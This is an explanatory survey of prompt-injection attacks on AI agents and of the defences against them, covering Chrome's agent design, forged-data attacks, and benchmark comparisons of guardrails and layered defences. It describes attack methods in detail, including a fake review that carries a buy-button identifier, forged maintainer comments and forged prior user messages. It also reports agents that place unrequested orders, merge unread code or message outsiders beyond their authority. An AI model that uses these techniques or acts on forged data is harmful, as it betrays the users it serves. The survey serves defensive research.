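Google tries to keep its Chrome agent useful on live sites where the user is signed in. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes a planning model that reads web pages and proposes each action. Google trains this model against known attacks and uses Spotlighting to make it favour the user's instructions. While the planner works, a classifier checks every page for injections and can stop an action prompted by a page that contains one.

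Before each proposed action runs, a second model, the User Alignment Critic, checks whether it serves the user's goal. The critic receives only metadata about the action, never raw web content, an approach borrowed from the dual-model pattern and CaMeL. If the planner proposes opening the user's bank account during the hotel search, the critic should veto the action and return the reason, so that the planner can try something else. After repeated failures, the planner can hand control back to the user.

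This isolation makes the critic harder to fool than a monitor that reads the same page as the planner. But the critic is still a model making a judgement, with less information than the planner. If a false review makes the planner choose an overpriced hotel, booking that hotel looks to the critic like what the user wanted. The critic also judges actions that the planner produces, so an attacker who hijacks the planner may be able to influence the critic indirectly. Parker says only that web content cannot poison the critic directly.

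Chrome also limits which sites the agent can use, through what Google calls Agent Origin Sets. An origin is roughly one website. The full design gives each task one list of origins the agent may read and another of origins where it may also click and type. In the hotel task, the email site might be on the first list and the booking site on the second. A planted review could not make the agent act on the bank's site, and advertisements from unrelated origins would never reach the model. But the agent can pass on what it has read to any site on the second list, so a malicious hotel site on that list could receive data from the user's email.

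The browser enforces the lists, but a gating function determines what goes on them. When the agent tries to visit a new page, this function is a variant of the critic. The limit is only as good as the function's decisions, as with the rules a model writes for Progent. Google's first version tracked only the list of sites where the agent may act.

Chrome has a check much like Safe Url, which restricts model-written addresses to known public ones. Ordinary code also triggers a request for the user's confirmation before the agent visits a listed sensitive site, such as a bank or medical service. The agent also needs permission to sign in with a saved password, which the model never sees. For purchases, payments and messages, Parker says the agent "will try to pause". This is a weaker promise because Chrome first has to recognise that the step is sensitive.

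### Which parts hold when the model is fooled

Several of these defences combine a fixed limit with someone's judgement, so a single feature often includes both a guardrail and a constraint.

| Part | Kind | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Training, Spotlighting and injection classifiers | Guardrail | The text is convincing enough |
| User Alignment Critic | Guardrail | A harmful action fits the task |
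| Agent Origin Sets | Constraint, but a model helps choose the sites | The harm happens on an approved site |
| Exact-address checks in ChatGPT and Chrome | Constraint, until the user opens an unknown link | The choice of public pages leaks data |
| Lockdown Mode | Constraint | A route is missing from its restrictions |
| Confirmation before listed sites and saved passwords | Constraint that relies on the user's judgement | The user approves without reading |
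| Confirmation before purchases and messages | Partly a guardrail | The agent does not pause |

Google automatically tests the agent against malicious sites and offers up to $20,000 to anyone who breaks its security boundaries, but Parker gives no attack success rates for Chrome. Google Cloud has since described the critic and the limits on origins as core protections of Chrome's auto browse feature.

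*Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy* (Roesner and Kohlbrenner, 2026), an outside study from the University of Washington, tested seven browsers with built-in or added assistants in January and February 2026. It focused on the same-origin policy, which stops one website from reading another's content in the same browser. A page can display a frame from another site, such as a bank, but cannot read it. An agent that can read both may pass the bank's content to the page.

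The researchers demonstrated this on Atlas in agent mode. Text they planted on a page made the agent include the frame's content in a summary and enter that summary into the page's own form, which sent it to the attacker. The attack worked because the agent can read across a boundary that the browser enforces between sites. Safe Url's stated guarantee does not cover data in forms.

They found the conditions for such an attack in Claude for Chrome, Perplexity's Comet and Chrome with Gemini, but did not demonstrate a full one. Chrome may have these conditions because the first version of its origin limits is simplified, whereas the full design hides frames from unrelated sites. The result shows that the separation between sites in Chrome would depend on its critic and classifier, but not that an injection would get past them.

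Brave, Edge and Firefox had stronger security in these tests, largely because their assistants could do less. The most restrictive browsers gave the model limited information about a page in a fixed format, while Atlas and Comet let it use the browser much as a person would. A user who only wants a summary of a hotel's reviews loses little by choosing a restrictive browser, but would have to book the room themselves.

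## Attacks that forge data instead of giving orders

Google's critic checks each action against the user's goal, and training against injection mostly teaches a model to ignore commands in what it reads. Neither helps much when the agent is pursuing the user's goal based on false information. In July 2026, researchers from Seoul National University and elsewhere showed how an outsider can cause this with a method they called agent data injection. The planted text imitates information that the agent has good reason to trust, such as the name of a comment's author or the identifier of a button, and contains no instruction.

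### A forged button and a forged author

When a browsing agent reads a shop's page, ordinary software first reduces the page to a list of elements, each with an identifier. The model chooses an identifier, and the software clicks the matching button. The model relies on the list as the software's own output, but the list also contains text written by customers. A hostile reviewer can write part of a review so that it looks like the entry for a harmless button but has the identifier of the "buy" button. The model then chooses that entry, and the software buys the product.

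Woohyuk Choi's *Agent Data Injection* reports that a single fake review misled Anthropic's Claude for Chrome, Google's Antigravity and the open-source Nanobrowser in this way. When a user asked Claude for Chrome to summarise a page's reviews, it placed an order the user had never asked for. Claude requested confirmation before it clicked, but the message named only the website, so even an attentive user could not have known which button Claude was about to click.

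In the coding example, the attacker fakes who wrote a comment. A developer asks an agent to fix an error by applying whatever the project's maintainer recommended in a public discussion on GitHub. Limiting the request to the maintainer is sensible because anyone can comment there. GitHub reports the true author of every comment, but names and comments reach the model in one block of text, so a stranger can write a comment that includes what looks like a separate comment from the maintainer. Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI were all vulnerable. They asked for approval before running the stranger's command, but the explanation they showed attributed it to the maintainer.

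In a related attack on the same three products, a contributor's description of a code change contained a forged record showing that the agent had already fetched the code. The agent reviewed the harmless code in that record and merged the real change without reading it.

The forgeries did not have to be exact. Attacks on GPT-5.2 still succeeded 36 to 43 percent of the time when the forgeries used punctuation that no parser would accept.

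### Tests on models and agents

The team first tested six models from 2025, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, on 157 small cases. Each model received a tool result and a simple question, such as who wrote the first comment or how many events a calendar contained. With structured data, such as emails and calendar entries, the models returned the forged information in 31.3 to 43.3 percent of attacks. With web pages, the rate was 33.3 percent for Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro and 100 percent for both OpenAI models. All the web rates without defenses are multiples of one-fifteenth, which suggests that each model faced only 15 web attacks, so small differences between models mean little.

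The team then added 108 data-forging attacks to AgentDojo and ran them against an agent built on GPT-5.2, with and without defences, using the benchmark's 935 ordinary injections as a comparison. Against the agent with no added defence, the data-forging attacks succeeded 49.1 percent of the time. The ordinary injections succeeded only 0.2 percent of the time, so the model's training had already made it resistant to them.

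| Defence | How it works | Success of forged data |
|---|---|---|
| None added | The model's own training | 49.1% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | A classifier screens incoming text | 50.0% |
| AlignmentCheck | A second model compares actions with the user's request | 45.4% |
| IsolateGPT | One model plans and separate agents carry out the steps | 40.7% |
| Random field names | Software adds an unpredictable code to each field's name | 28.7% |
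| CaMeL without policies | A quarantined model reads outside data | 25.0% |
| CaMeL with ordinary policies | Software also checks where data came from | 23.1% |
| Progent | Rules restrict tool calls and their arguments | 22.2% |
| CaMeL in strict mode | Software also tracks indirect influence | 0% |

The first two guardrails on the list barely helped. Prompt Guard 2 flagged 326 of the ordinary injections but none of the forgeries. AlignmentCheck allowed 94 of the 108 attacks and referred the other 14 to a person, but gave the right reason for only one of those 14. This weakness is predictable because AlignmentCheck compares the agent's actions with the user's request, and the agent was doing what the user had asked. Chrome's critic makes a similar comparison and might miss the same attacks, although the team did not test it.

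Progent stopped an attack when its rules happened to restrict the forged value, such as the recipient of a payment. Its rate of 22.2 percent is much worse than the rates below 6 percent in the four earlier tests, where the attacks mostly tried to make the agent do something new. In this test, the attack could use a tool call that the task needed and change only one argument to a false value.

Without policies, CaMeL failed because the quarantined model extracted a forged value, which the program then used as planned. The policies should have caught many of these values, but CaMeL's code dropped the label whenever the quarantined model extracted a value. The team reported this as a bug, which CaMeL's guarantee does not cover.

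Strict mode stopped every attack, but the agent completed only 36.5 percent of its legitimate tasks, compared with 86.5 percent when undefended and 81.4 percent with Progent. The team had also extended CaMeL's policies to cover the agent's final answer, which may have contributed to the drop in completed tasks. A repaired version of CaMeL's ordinary mode might stop more attacks without losing so many tasks, but the team tested only the faulty version. The measured attack success rates may understate what a determined attacker could achieve, because the team used the same 108 attacks against every defence without optimising them for each one.

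OpenAI, Google and Anthropic acknowledged the reports, while Nanobrowser had not replied, according to the news site Forkast. The flaws had no entries in the public vulnerability record. Choi mentions no fix and writes that the click attack still worked on the latest models at the time, including Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic has since released newer models.

### Keeping trusted fields apart

The researchers say all of these attacks work because agents do not isolate trusted data from untrusted data. Earlier defences tried to separate the user's instructions from tool results, but a tool result can itself mix trusted and untrusted data. For example, GitHub vouches for the name of a comment's author but not for what the comment says.

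A partial remedy is to make the trusted parts hard to imitate. ChatGPT Atlas resisted the fake review because it gives page elements random identifiers that a reviewer cannot predict. In the tests on single models, random identifiers stopped every web attack unless the attacker knew the right identifier, in which case 60 to 100 percent of attacks succeeded. Adding random codes to field names also helped the AgentDojo agent, which still completed 83.3 percent of its tasks. The attacks that got through added a whole forged entry to a list, such as an extra transaction that the agent included in a total. These entries worked without the codes because the agent never had to look up a particular field.

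Another defense takes any text an outsider wrote and strips out punctuation that could imitate structure. This cut the attack success rate on structured data to 3 percent or less, but it also damaged web addresses and file paths that legitimate tasks needed. Accuracy without an attack fell from 81–85 percent to 68–72 percent.

Real isolation would require changes to the frameworks that connect models to tools. Most tools return one block of text. The framework would instead have to keep the fields separate, label each one by who could have written it, and let ordinary software use the trusted ones directly. In the GitHub example, software could discard every comment not written by a maintainer before passing the rest to the model. An approval screen would also have to take the author's name from GitHub's records instead of from the model. FIDES already labels individual fields, but it depends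 on someone labelling them correctly.

*Caging the Agents* (2026) describes a security design for AI agents in healthcare that partly separates verified data from untrusted content. Software puts verified details about a message's sender in an "envelope" and marks display names, quoted messages and tool results as untrusted. But the model still receives all of this as text, with an instruction to trust only the envelope. The separation can fail if the model misreads that text, so it is a guardrail rather than an architectural limit. According to the paper, marking untrusted content should reduce the risk but not eliminate it.

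### When the sender is real but the claim may be false

Separate fields can establish who wrote a message, but not whether its contents are true. Suppose an employee emails to request a travel refund and says that the head of department has approved it. The sender is genuine and the request is ordinary, but whether the agent should pay depends on whether the approval exists.

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, use this example to argue that prompt injection is not fundamentally a problem of instructions hidden in data. An agent that ignores every claim in an email will also ignore real approvals. Abdelnabi was one of the researchers who introduced indirect prompt injection in 2023. The paper appeared in May 2026 and was revised in November.

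It draws on contextual integrity, a theory of privacy that the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum set out in 2004. Under this theory, a flow of information is proper when it fits the norms of its setting. A patient's test result may go to the patient's doctor but not to an employer. Each norm specifies five things: the sender, the receiver, the person the information is about, the type of information, and the condition under which it may flow, such as consent. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian apply the same five to an agent's actions, treating an action as a flow from whoever requested it, through the agent, to whoever it affects. A comment with a forged author then has a false sender, and a refund request with an invented approval has a false condition.

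### How easily agents accept a false context

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian tested filters on 4,200 pairs of office emails that differed in one clause. In one version the sender claimed that the recipient's assistant already had permission to reply, and in the other the sender said something neutral, such as that an automated reply would be fine. Two versions of Prompt Guard had AUCs of 0.43 and 0.59 at telling them apart, where guessing would give 0.5. A better classifier could probably learn to recognise claims of permission, but it still could not determine which were true.

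An agent built on Llama 3.3 70B then handled the emails for users who had asked only for a task such as a summary. It replied to 54.0 percent of the emails that claimed permission and to 49.8 percent of the others, so the false claim explains little of the failure. The rates rose to 88.2 and 85.1 percent with MetaSecAlign, a version of the same model trained to resist injected commands, so this training had not taught the model the limits of what its user had authorised.

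Claude Sonnet 4.6 replied to far fewer of the emails that claimed permission, only 0.67 percent. The researchers then had another copy of the model revise the emails, with up to 45 tries in each of 150 scenarios. This attack succeeded in 96.7 percent of the scenarios. The most common method was to forge an earlier message from the user, which the agent accepted as the user's permission. Without changes, the best emails also succeeded 63.3 percent of the time on GPT-5.4 and 92.6 percent on Gemini 3 Pro.

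These results need some qualification because an attack counted as successful if the agent sent any email, even a routine confirmation, and the agent's instructions told it to act without asking the user when it judged a reply appropriate. Software could also check the most common forgery, since a mail system keeps a record of what its user has sent. When the attacker had to rely on persuasion instead of forged permission, it rarely succeeded against Sonnet 4.6. Its success rate against GPT-5.2 was 79.0 percent, but some of the successful attack emails broke the rules by claiming the user had agreed.

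Agents also misjudged their authority when nobody was trying to deceive them. In 100 scenarios, a colleague's email combined a task the agent was allowed to do with a request to message someone outside the organisation, which it was not allowed to do. GPT-5.2 sent the outside message in 65 percent of cases, GPT-5.4 in 34 percent and Sonnet 4.6 in 6 percent. When the user stated that outside messages needed sign-off, the rate fell to 12 percent for GPT-5.2 and to zero for the other two. A clear instruction from the user may prevent many honest mistakes, though this test included no attacker trying to get around it.

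### The impossibility argument

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian argue that no fixed policy can stop every attack on context without also blocking some legitimate requests. An attacker can falsely assert any fact that would make an action proper, and an agent that cannot check such assertions must accept some false ones or reject some true ones. Even if the agent has every detail of the request right, the attacker can give it a false reason to act, such as a claim that an important client will leave unless someone confirms a meeting today. If the claim were true, confirming the meeting would serve the user.

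The revised paper includes a short proof. Suppose two situations look identical to the agent after it has made every check available to it, but the action is proper in one, and an attacker has created the same appearance in the other. Let *p* be the probability that the agent acts, which must be the same in both situations because they look the same. The agent therefore carries out the attack with probability *p* and blocks the proper action with probability 1 − *p*. The two error rates add up to 1, so at least one is 50 percent or more.

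The proof is sound, but it assumes that such a pair of situations exists. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian state that it does not show this for every deployment. Whether a pair exists depends on what the agent can verify and what the attacker can control. Their broader claim is that an attacker can always construct a suitable context, but this is a prediction about increasingly autonomous agents that the theorem does not prove.

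### What a rule that ignores context costs

Suppose a company's software never lets an agent send files to an outside address. In the terms of the proof, *p* is zero. An attacker can invent any approval or emergency without changing the result, because the rule doesn't depend on the reason for sending a file. The argument still applies to this rule, but only in that the agent also refuses every honest request to send a file outside.

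How much that matters depends on how often legitimate work needs the forbidden action. Blocking remote images in Copilot's answers would have inconvenienced users very little. Strict CaMeL hinders legitimate work far more. Its decisions depend on where data came from, so it is not a flat ban, but claims made in the data do not affect them, and the agent completed 50 percentage points fewer tasks.

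One kind of error can also be worse than the other. Suppose a share *q* of the requests that look alike are attacks, each successful attack does harm *H*, and each honest request is worth *B*. Always acting then loses *qH* per request on average, and always refusing loses (1 − *q*)*B*, so refusing is better when *qH* is greater than (1 − *q*)*B*. If a wrongful payment does 100 times as much harm as a rightful one does good, the company should refuse once more than about 1 percent of such requests are attacks. Acting on some of them at random never beats the better fixed choice, because its average loss lies between those of always acting and always refusing.

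A company can avoid much of this problem by verifying the fact that matters. If only the head of department can enter approvals in the expenses system, software can look up the refund there and ignore the email's claim about it. True and false claims then no longer look alike, so the proof does not apply. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian accept this, and recommend that a system layer verify claims while the model reasons about the context. But they object that attackers can invent endless contexts, while each check covers only some of them. That is a serious problem for a general assistant, but a much smaller one for an agent that only pays refunds, because every payment depends on the same few facts. No database can confirm that a client is about to leave, so an agent that receives such a claim has to ask its user or risk being wrong.

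## Eight defences compared on realistic tasks

A realistic test of prompt injection has to consider who may decide what. Whether an agent should pay a refund, for example, depends on who approved it. In *METAPI*, Wang, Xiang and colleagues (2026) built a tool that takes this into account when converting existing benchmarks of agent ability into injection tests, and used it to compare eight defences. Peiran Wang, the first author, also led the 2026 review of 78 papers on the subject.

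The team complains that injection benchmarks are small and change slowly. AgentDojo has 97 tasks in simple simulations, while the command-line test Terminal-Bench had two new versions in July and August 2026. Ability benchmarks already have realistic tasks, tools and scoring, so MetaPI only has to add an attacker.

### Bystanders and participants

MetaPI sorts the text an agent reads by whether its owner is a bystander or a participant. A bystander owns text that the agent merely comes across, such as an unrelated email in the same inbox, while a participant owns text that the task needs, such as the bill the user wants paid.

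A bystander has no role in the task, so any attempt they make to redirect the agent is an attack. A participant is allowed to influence part of the task, and attacks only by going beyond that part. A job applicant may describe their own qualifications in a CV, but may not tell the recruiter's agent to hire them or claim that the personnel department has approved the hire. A company may change the amount on its own bill, but a stranger who changes that amount by email is making an attack.

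The rule separates prompt injection from ordinary dishonesty, which no injection defence could be expected to stop. An inflated bill still costs the user money, but MetaPI does not measure that loss. A language model applies the rule and includes an attack when it cannot decide, so some attacks may be borderline.

MetaPI also distinguishes two attack goals. Some attacks change an action the task already requires, for example by replacing the recipient of a payment. Others add an action, such as sending someone the user's password.

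### How the test works

The agent first does each task without an attack. A model then analyses the record of that run to find which actions the task required, what information they depended on and who owned it. It chooses a goal for the attack and a place where an outsider could plausibly write. An attacker model drafts a text, tries it on the agent and revises it, for up to 12 rounds. Finally, the agent repeats the whole task with a defence switched on.

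The team started with 50 tasks from each of three benchmarks and ended with 183 attacks on 107 tasks. One benchmark, AppWorld, simulates a personal assistant with nine consumer apps. In another, VitaBench, a customer-service agent talks to a simulated customer. By default, DeepSeek's V4 Flash was both the agent and the attacker.

Each pair of figures in the table gives the attack success rate, then utility without an attack, both in percent. Utility is the benchmark's own score, which gives partial credit in AppWorld and VitaBench. PromptArmor here is a research defence that shares its name with the security company.

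| Defence | What it does | AppWorld | VitaBench | Terminal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 50.0 / 82.5 | 45.9 / 96.0 | 44.4 / 82.2 |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request around each tool result | 20.8 / 73.6 | 24.7 / 88.8 | 22.2 / 68.9 |
| Spotlighting | Marks each tool result as data | 25.0 / 80.4 | 20.0 / 92.6 | 37.8 / 77.8 |
| PromptArmor | A model finds planted text and deletes it | 35.4 / 78.0 | 43.5 / 90.5 | 35.6 / 82.2 |
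| DataSentinel | Tests whether the text disrupts a detector model | 41.7 / 77.1 | 43.5 / 92.5 | 28.9 / 73.3 |
| MELON | Stops the run if the agent proposes similar tool calls without the user's request | 35.4 / 65.1 | 25.9 / 88.5 | 26.7 / 66.7 |
| MetaSecAlign | Replaces the agent's model with one trained to ignore planted commands | 2.1 / 22.9 | 11.8 / 13.6 | Ran out of memory |
| DRIFT | Checks tool calls against a plan made from the request | 22.9 / 70.5 | 18.8 / 83.7 | 8.9 / 68.9 |
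| CaMeL | Writes a program before reading any data | 0.0 / 33.7 | Incompatible | 0.0 / 0.0 |

No defence combined strong security with strong utility. Spotlighting came closest on AppWorld, where it halved attack success and lowered utility by about two points, but a quarter of the attacks still worked. On Terminal-Bench it stopped only 3 of the 20 attacks that had succeeded without it.

Defences with lower utility were not always more secure. DRIFT beat MELON on both utility and security in AppWorld and Terminal-Bench. Small differences mean little, however, because each figure comes from a single run. The AppWorld comparison used 48 attacks, so Spotlighting's 25.0 percent and DRIFT's 22.9 percent represent 12 and 11 successes.

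### Why changed arguments get through

On AppWorld, attacks that changed a planned action generally succeeded more often than attacks that added a new one. Success rates did not differ consistently between text belonging to a bystander and text belonging to a participant.

In one VitaBench case, a customer ordered lunch for delivery to their workplace. Merchants may set the names and prices of their own dishes, but this one used a product field to claim that the customer's address had changed. The agent mistook the claim for a platform record and sent the order to the attacker's address, even after the simulated customer questioned it. MELON missed the attack because the agent placed the order only at the customer's request.

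DRIFT stopped that attack, but it writes its checklist of permitted arguments before the agent reads anything. The right value often can't be determined that early, and DRIFT then skips the check. Progent's rule writer had the same difficulty with a bill "like last month".

The figures may overstate how well the guardrails work. MetaPI can give the attacker a description of the defence, but judging by the costs they report, Wang and colleagues appear to have refined each text once and reused it against every defence. An attacker who worked on one defence at a time would probably do better, as Nasr and colleagues' search attack did against Spotlighting.

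Without a defence, other models resisted attacks better than DeepSeek's, but attacks on AppWorld still succeeded more than 20 percent of the time against GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5 and Kimi K3. When GPT-5.6 Luna was the attacker, it succeeded only 29 percent of the time because its safety training made it refuse to write injections.

### What the low scores leave out

CaMeL's attack success rates of zero are weaker evidence of security than they appear, because it plans its own route through a task and in many runs never reached the planted text. On AppWorld, it reached the place where the text was planted in 20 of the 48 attacks. None of those 20 succeeded, but with so few attempts the true success rate could still be as high as about 14 percent. Even in those 20, the software connecting CaMeL to the benchmark sometimes gave it the original data instead of the altered version. On Terminal-Bench,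 it completed no tasks and reached none of the attacks.

The team also ran CaMeL without its data policies, the version that had let through a quarter of the forged-data attacks. The drop in AppWorld utility from 82.5 to 33.7 percent therefore comes from planning in advance, since there were no data policies to block any actions.

MetaSecAlign's low rates have a similar explanation. The version tested was built on a small Llama model with 8 billion parameters, and the team did not test that model without MetaSecAlign's training. The trained model got far enough to encounter only 4 of the AppWorld attacks, and one succeeded. On VitaBench it encountered 28, and 10 succeeded.

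The scoring rule matters most for architectural constraints. For 149 of the 183 attacks, software counts a success when the agent requests the harmful tool call, whether or not the call would run. If a hijacked agent tries to send a password to a server that the network blocks, MetaPI records a success even though the password never leaves. Sandboxes, permissions and egress controls that act after the request therefore get no credit. The test measures one part of expected loss, the probability that an attack hijacks the agent, but almost nothing about the damage that would follow.

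### Tasks that contain helpful instructions

AgentDyn, the benchmark on which Progent lost most of its utility, tests a different weakness. Li and colleagues count only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks as requiring the agent to change its plan as it works. They also object that AgentDojo contains few helpful instructions from third parties, so a defence can score well by making the agent ignore all third-party instructions. Each of AgentDyn's 60 tasks includes at least one helpful instruction that the agent must follow, such as a shop's request to confirm a purchase with a code sent by email.

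They ran ten defences against 560 attacks of a standard kind. These are the results with GPT-4o, except that MetaSecAlign is its own model, here the larger version with 70 billion parameters:

| Defence | Attack success | Utility, no attack | Utility under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.8% | 53.3% | 55.5% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 31.2% | 63.3% | 56.1% |
| Spotlighting | 27.6% | 55.0% | 52.2% |
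| PromptGuard 2 | 27.2% | 60.0% | 20.8% |
| MetaSecAlign | 9.0% | 55.0% | 53.4% |
| Tool filter | 4.2% | 8.3% | 4.9% |
| Progent | 1.7% | 6.7% | 5.8% |
| PIGuard | 1.7% | 10.0% | 1.5% |
| Protect AI | 0.9% | 0.0% | 0.6% |
| DRIFT | 0.8% | 30.0% | 27.1% |
| CaMeL | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Classifiers, like constraints, can reduce utility. PIGuard and Protect AI did about as badly as the tool filter because they could not tell helpful instructions from hostile ones. PromptGuard 2 let the agent work normally until it detected an attack, then discarded the whole tool result, including the part the user needed.

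MetaSecAlign had the best balance between security and utility. The Llama model it was trained from completed only 10.0 percent of the tasks, so the training did not reduce utility here. MetaSecAlign's poor results in MetaPI are probably due in large part to the smaller model.

Agents often stopped to ask the user for confirmation, so the team instructed them all to finish without asking. This put the constraints at a disadvantage, because a real product could let the user approve a blocked step, although it would interrupt the user more often.

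These attacks barely work against newer models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 with no defence completed 71.7 percent of the tasks, and 0.9 percent of attacks succeeded. Adding Progent cut its utility to 16.7 percent and barely improved security. Li and colleagues concede that their attacks are weak against recent models, and adapting them to the scenarios raised the success rate only to 3.0 percent. MetaPI's refined attacks did much better against even newer models, so the low figures are partly due to weak attacks.

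Ma and colleagues' AutoDojo benchmark refines injections using only whether each attempt worked. Against PIGuard on GPT-4o mini, it raised attack success from zero to 28.0 percent, while Progent resisted the attacks. Attacks succeeded much more often when the user left the action to be determined by what the agent read, as in "do what the email asks". Such requests also give a permission system the least to check against, so the tasks where constraints reduce utility most are often the ones that most need protection.

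### Nine ways in which attacks differ

Both benchmarks test some kinds of attack more than others. *The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026) describes attacks by nine yes-or-no properties, each of which affects what a defence must detect. For example, an attack may come from a source the system trusts, arrive in several pieces, wait for a condition, or write itself into the agent's memory. It may also add an action or change only the content of a planned one.

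Any two of the nine properties can combine in four ways, which makes 144 combinations in total. Nine existing benchmarks together did not cover 19 of these, or 13.2 percent, and most of the 19 involved the less common properties. So a defence can score well on thousands of attacks that are much alike.

The researchers then took 40 AgentDojo office cases and had a model rewrite each one so that the attack waited for a condition, concerned the user's own topic and changed only content. GPT-5.6 Luna had resisted all 40 original attacks with no defence. On the rewritten cases, 17.5 percent succeeded:

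| Defence | Attack success on rewritten cases | Utility under attack |
|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | 2.5% | 27.5% |
| PromptArmor | 7.5% | 90% |
| DeBERTa, a small classifier | 7.5% | 40% |

With MELON, 20 percent of attacks succeeded, one more than with no defence. CaMeL let through one attack and PromptArmor three, a difference that could easily be chance, but their difference in utility is unlikely to be. On this evidence PromptArmor is the better choice for most office work. However, nobody refined these attacks to beat it, and it stopped far fewer in MetaPI, where the attacker had up to 12 rounds to refine each text.

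### Whether security has to cost utility

The trade-off appears in all three studies, most clearly for CaMeL. Its developers reported 77 percent utility on AgentDojo, but it scored 33.7 percent on AppWorld and 27.5 percent on the rewritten cases, and completed no tasks on AgentDyn or Terminal-Bench. Its scores are lower where the agent can plan less of the task before it reads anything.

A constraint can also reduce utility without a clear security benefit. *INFUSE* (2026), another injection benchmark, adapted Progent and a CaMeL-style control to agents that work through shell commands. Neither reduced attack success by a distinguishable amount, and Progent cut utility by 64 to 75 percent on three of four models. These results are for the adaptations and may not hold for the original systems.

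Model training can have a similar hidden drawback. *Security–Fidelity Tradeoffs* (2026) distinguishes between models that treat a planted instruction as data and models that ignore the whole passage, including content the user wanted. Ordinary tests count both as successes. Models often became safer by ignoring more, although further training recovered some of the lost content.

Two systems have largely avoided the trade-off between security and utility on AgentDojo. *EvoSafeHarness* (2026) reports 82.8 percent utility, compared with 41.0 percent for CaMeL, and no successful attacks, but its developers had optimised it on that benchmark. *KAIROS* (Hempel, Loose and colleagues, 2026) provides stronger evidence. It cut attack success from 47.0 to 2.7 percent while utility stayed level, at 85.1 percent compared with 82.7 percent undefended. It also kept its advantage on open-ended tasks and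 against an attacker who rewrote injections to beat it.

KAIROS runs the agent in a virtual machine and checks every file change and network request that leaves it. Fixed rules decide the clear cases. In unclear cases, KAIROS holds the action and lets the agent continue with a private copy of the files. For example, a stranger's set-up guide might make a coding agent install a script. The installation may be legitimate, so KAIROS holds it. If the script later tries to send out the user's secret key, the rules block the request, and a language model that reviews the held actions discards the script.

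When Hempel and colleagues had KAIROS refuse every action the rules could not approve, attack success stayed about the same but utility fell to 42.7 percent. The model's judgement therefore recovered half of the agent's utility. An attacker who deceives that model can get a held action released but cannot overturn a refusal made by the rules.

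## Experiments that stack several defences

OWASP and the NCSC advise developers to layer their defences, as KAIROS does, because one may catch attacks that another misses. A second layer helps less if it misses many of the same attacks as the first, or if the agent can no longer do its work with both switched on.

### When layers multiply

Suppose one defence misses 20 percent of attacks and another misses 10 percent. If they fail independently, both miss 0.2 × 0.1, or 2 percent. But an attack that is hard for one defence to recognise is often hard for another too. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the general formula for two defences that judge the same input. The share of attacks that gets past both is:

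*p*₁*p*₂ + *r*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two miss rates, and *r* is the correlation between the failures. The formula rearranges the definition of correlation, in which *r* is the joint failure rate minus *p*₁*p*₂, divided by the product of the two standard deviations, each √(*p*(1 − *p*)). When the defences fail independently, *r* is zero and the miss rates multiply.

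In the example, the square root is √(0.2 × 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.9), or 0.12. If *r* is 0.5, both defences miss 0.02 + 0.5 × 0.12, or 8 percent of attacks, four times the 2 percent expected if they were independent. The better defence alone misses 10 percent, so adding the weaker one lowers the miss rate by only two percentage points. With these miss rates, *r* can't exceed about 0.67. At that value, every attack that beats the better defence also beats the weaker one, so the weaker one adds nothing.

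The formula assumes that both defences receive the same input. In an agent, the first layer often changes the second layer's input, so the effect of a stack has to be measured.

### Thirteen defences in 66 set-ups

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *DEFENSE COMPOSER*, ran the largest such measurement, with more than 26,000 agent runs. They implemented 13 published defences and compared 66 set-ups: no defence, each defence alone, and ordered stacks of two, three or four. In the main comparison, they tested every set-up on the same AgentDojo tasks and fixed attacks, with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the agent. Each set-up had 40 runs without an attack and 240 with one.

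Twelve of the 13 defences are guardrails that mark, rewrite, clean or judge text or proposed actions. The other is AgentDojo's tool filter, in which a model chooses tools based only on the user's request and software then offers the agent only those tools. The choice depends on a model's judgement, but planted text arrives too late to influence it.

The table shows some of the stacks, followed by three systems that the team ran for reference because they change how the agent itself works. Delimiters are markers around each tool result, and CommandSans deletes text that resembles a command.

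| Set-up | Tasks completed, no attack | Attack success | Tokens used, relative to no defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 80.0% | 13.3% | 1.00 |
| Delimiters | 92.5% | 11.2% | 1.29 |
| Tool filter | 52.5% | 4.2% | 0.47 |
| Delimiters + tool filter | 77.5% | 0.4% | 0.60 |
| Delimiters + tool filter + CommandSans | 50.0% | 3.3% | 2.40 |
| Spotlighting + PromptArmor + TaskShield + CommandSans | 5.0% | 0.0% | 3.14 |
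| MELON | 50.0% | 0.0% | 1.32 |
| Spotlighting + Progent | 35.0% | 0.0% | 2.36 |
| CaMeL | 30.0% | 0.0% | 4.86 |

The best combination was simple, pairing delimiters with the tool filter. One attack in 240 succeeded, and the agent used fewer tokens than with no defence. Under attack, it completed 75.0 percent of tasks, compared with 63.8 percent undefended. Without an attack, the pair reduced task completion by 2.5 points, but this is probably an underestimate. When the team doubled the sample, the agent completed 70.0 percent of tasks with the pair and 78.8 percent undefended. On two other models, Qwen-Max and DeepSeek V4 Pro, the loss was 15 points.

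The separate attack success rates for delimiters and the tool filter multiply to about 0.5 percent, so this pair did about as well as two independent defences would. The tool filter and CommandSans did worse than independent defences would. Alone, they let through 4.2 and 8.8 percent of attacks, rates that multiply to 0.4 percent, but together they let through 3.3 percent, which corresponds to an *r* of about 0.5 in the formula. Both comparisons are rough, because they depend on a few successful attacks and because stacked defences change each other's input.

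Most pairs gained little over a single defence. The team compared 13 pairs that combined a defence on text with one on tools or actions. On average, 1.7 percent of attacks succeeded against these pairs, only half a percentage point less than against the more secure member alone. The agent's task completion rate was 16 points lower than with the more useful member alone. Against pairs of text defences, an average of 7.1 percent of attacks succeeded, and task completion fell by almost 20 points.

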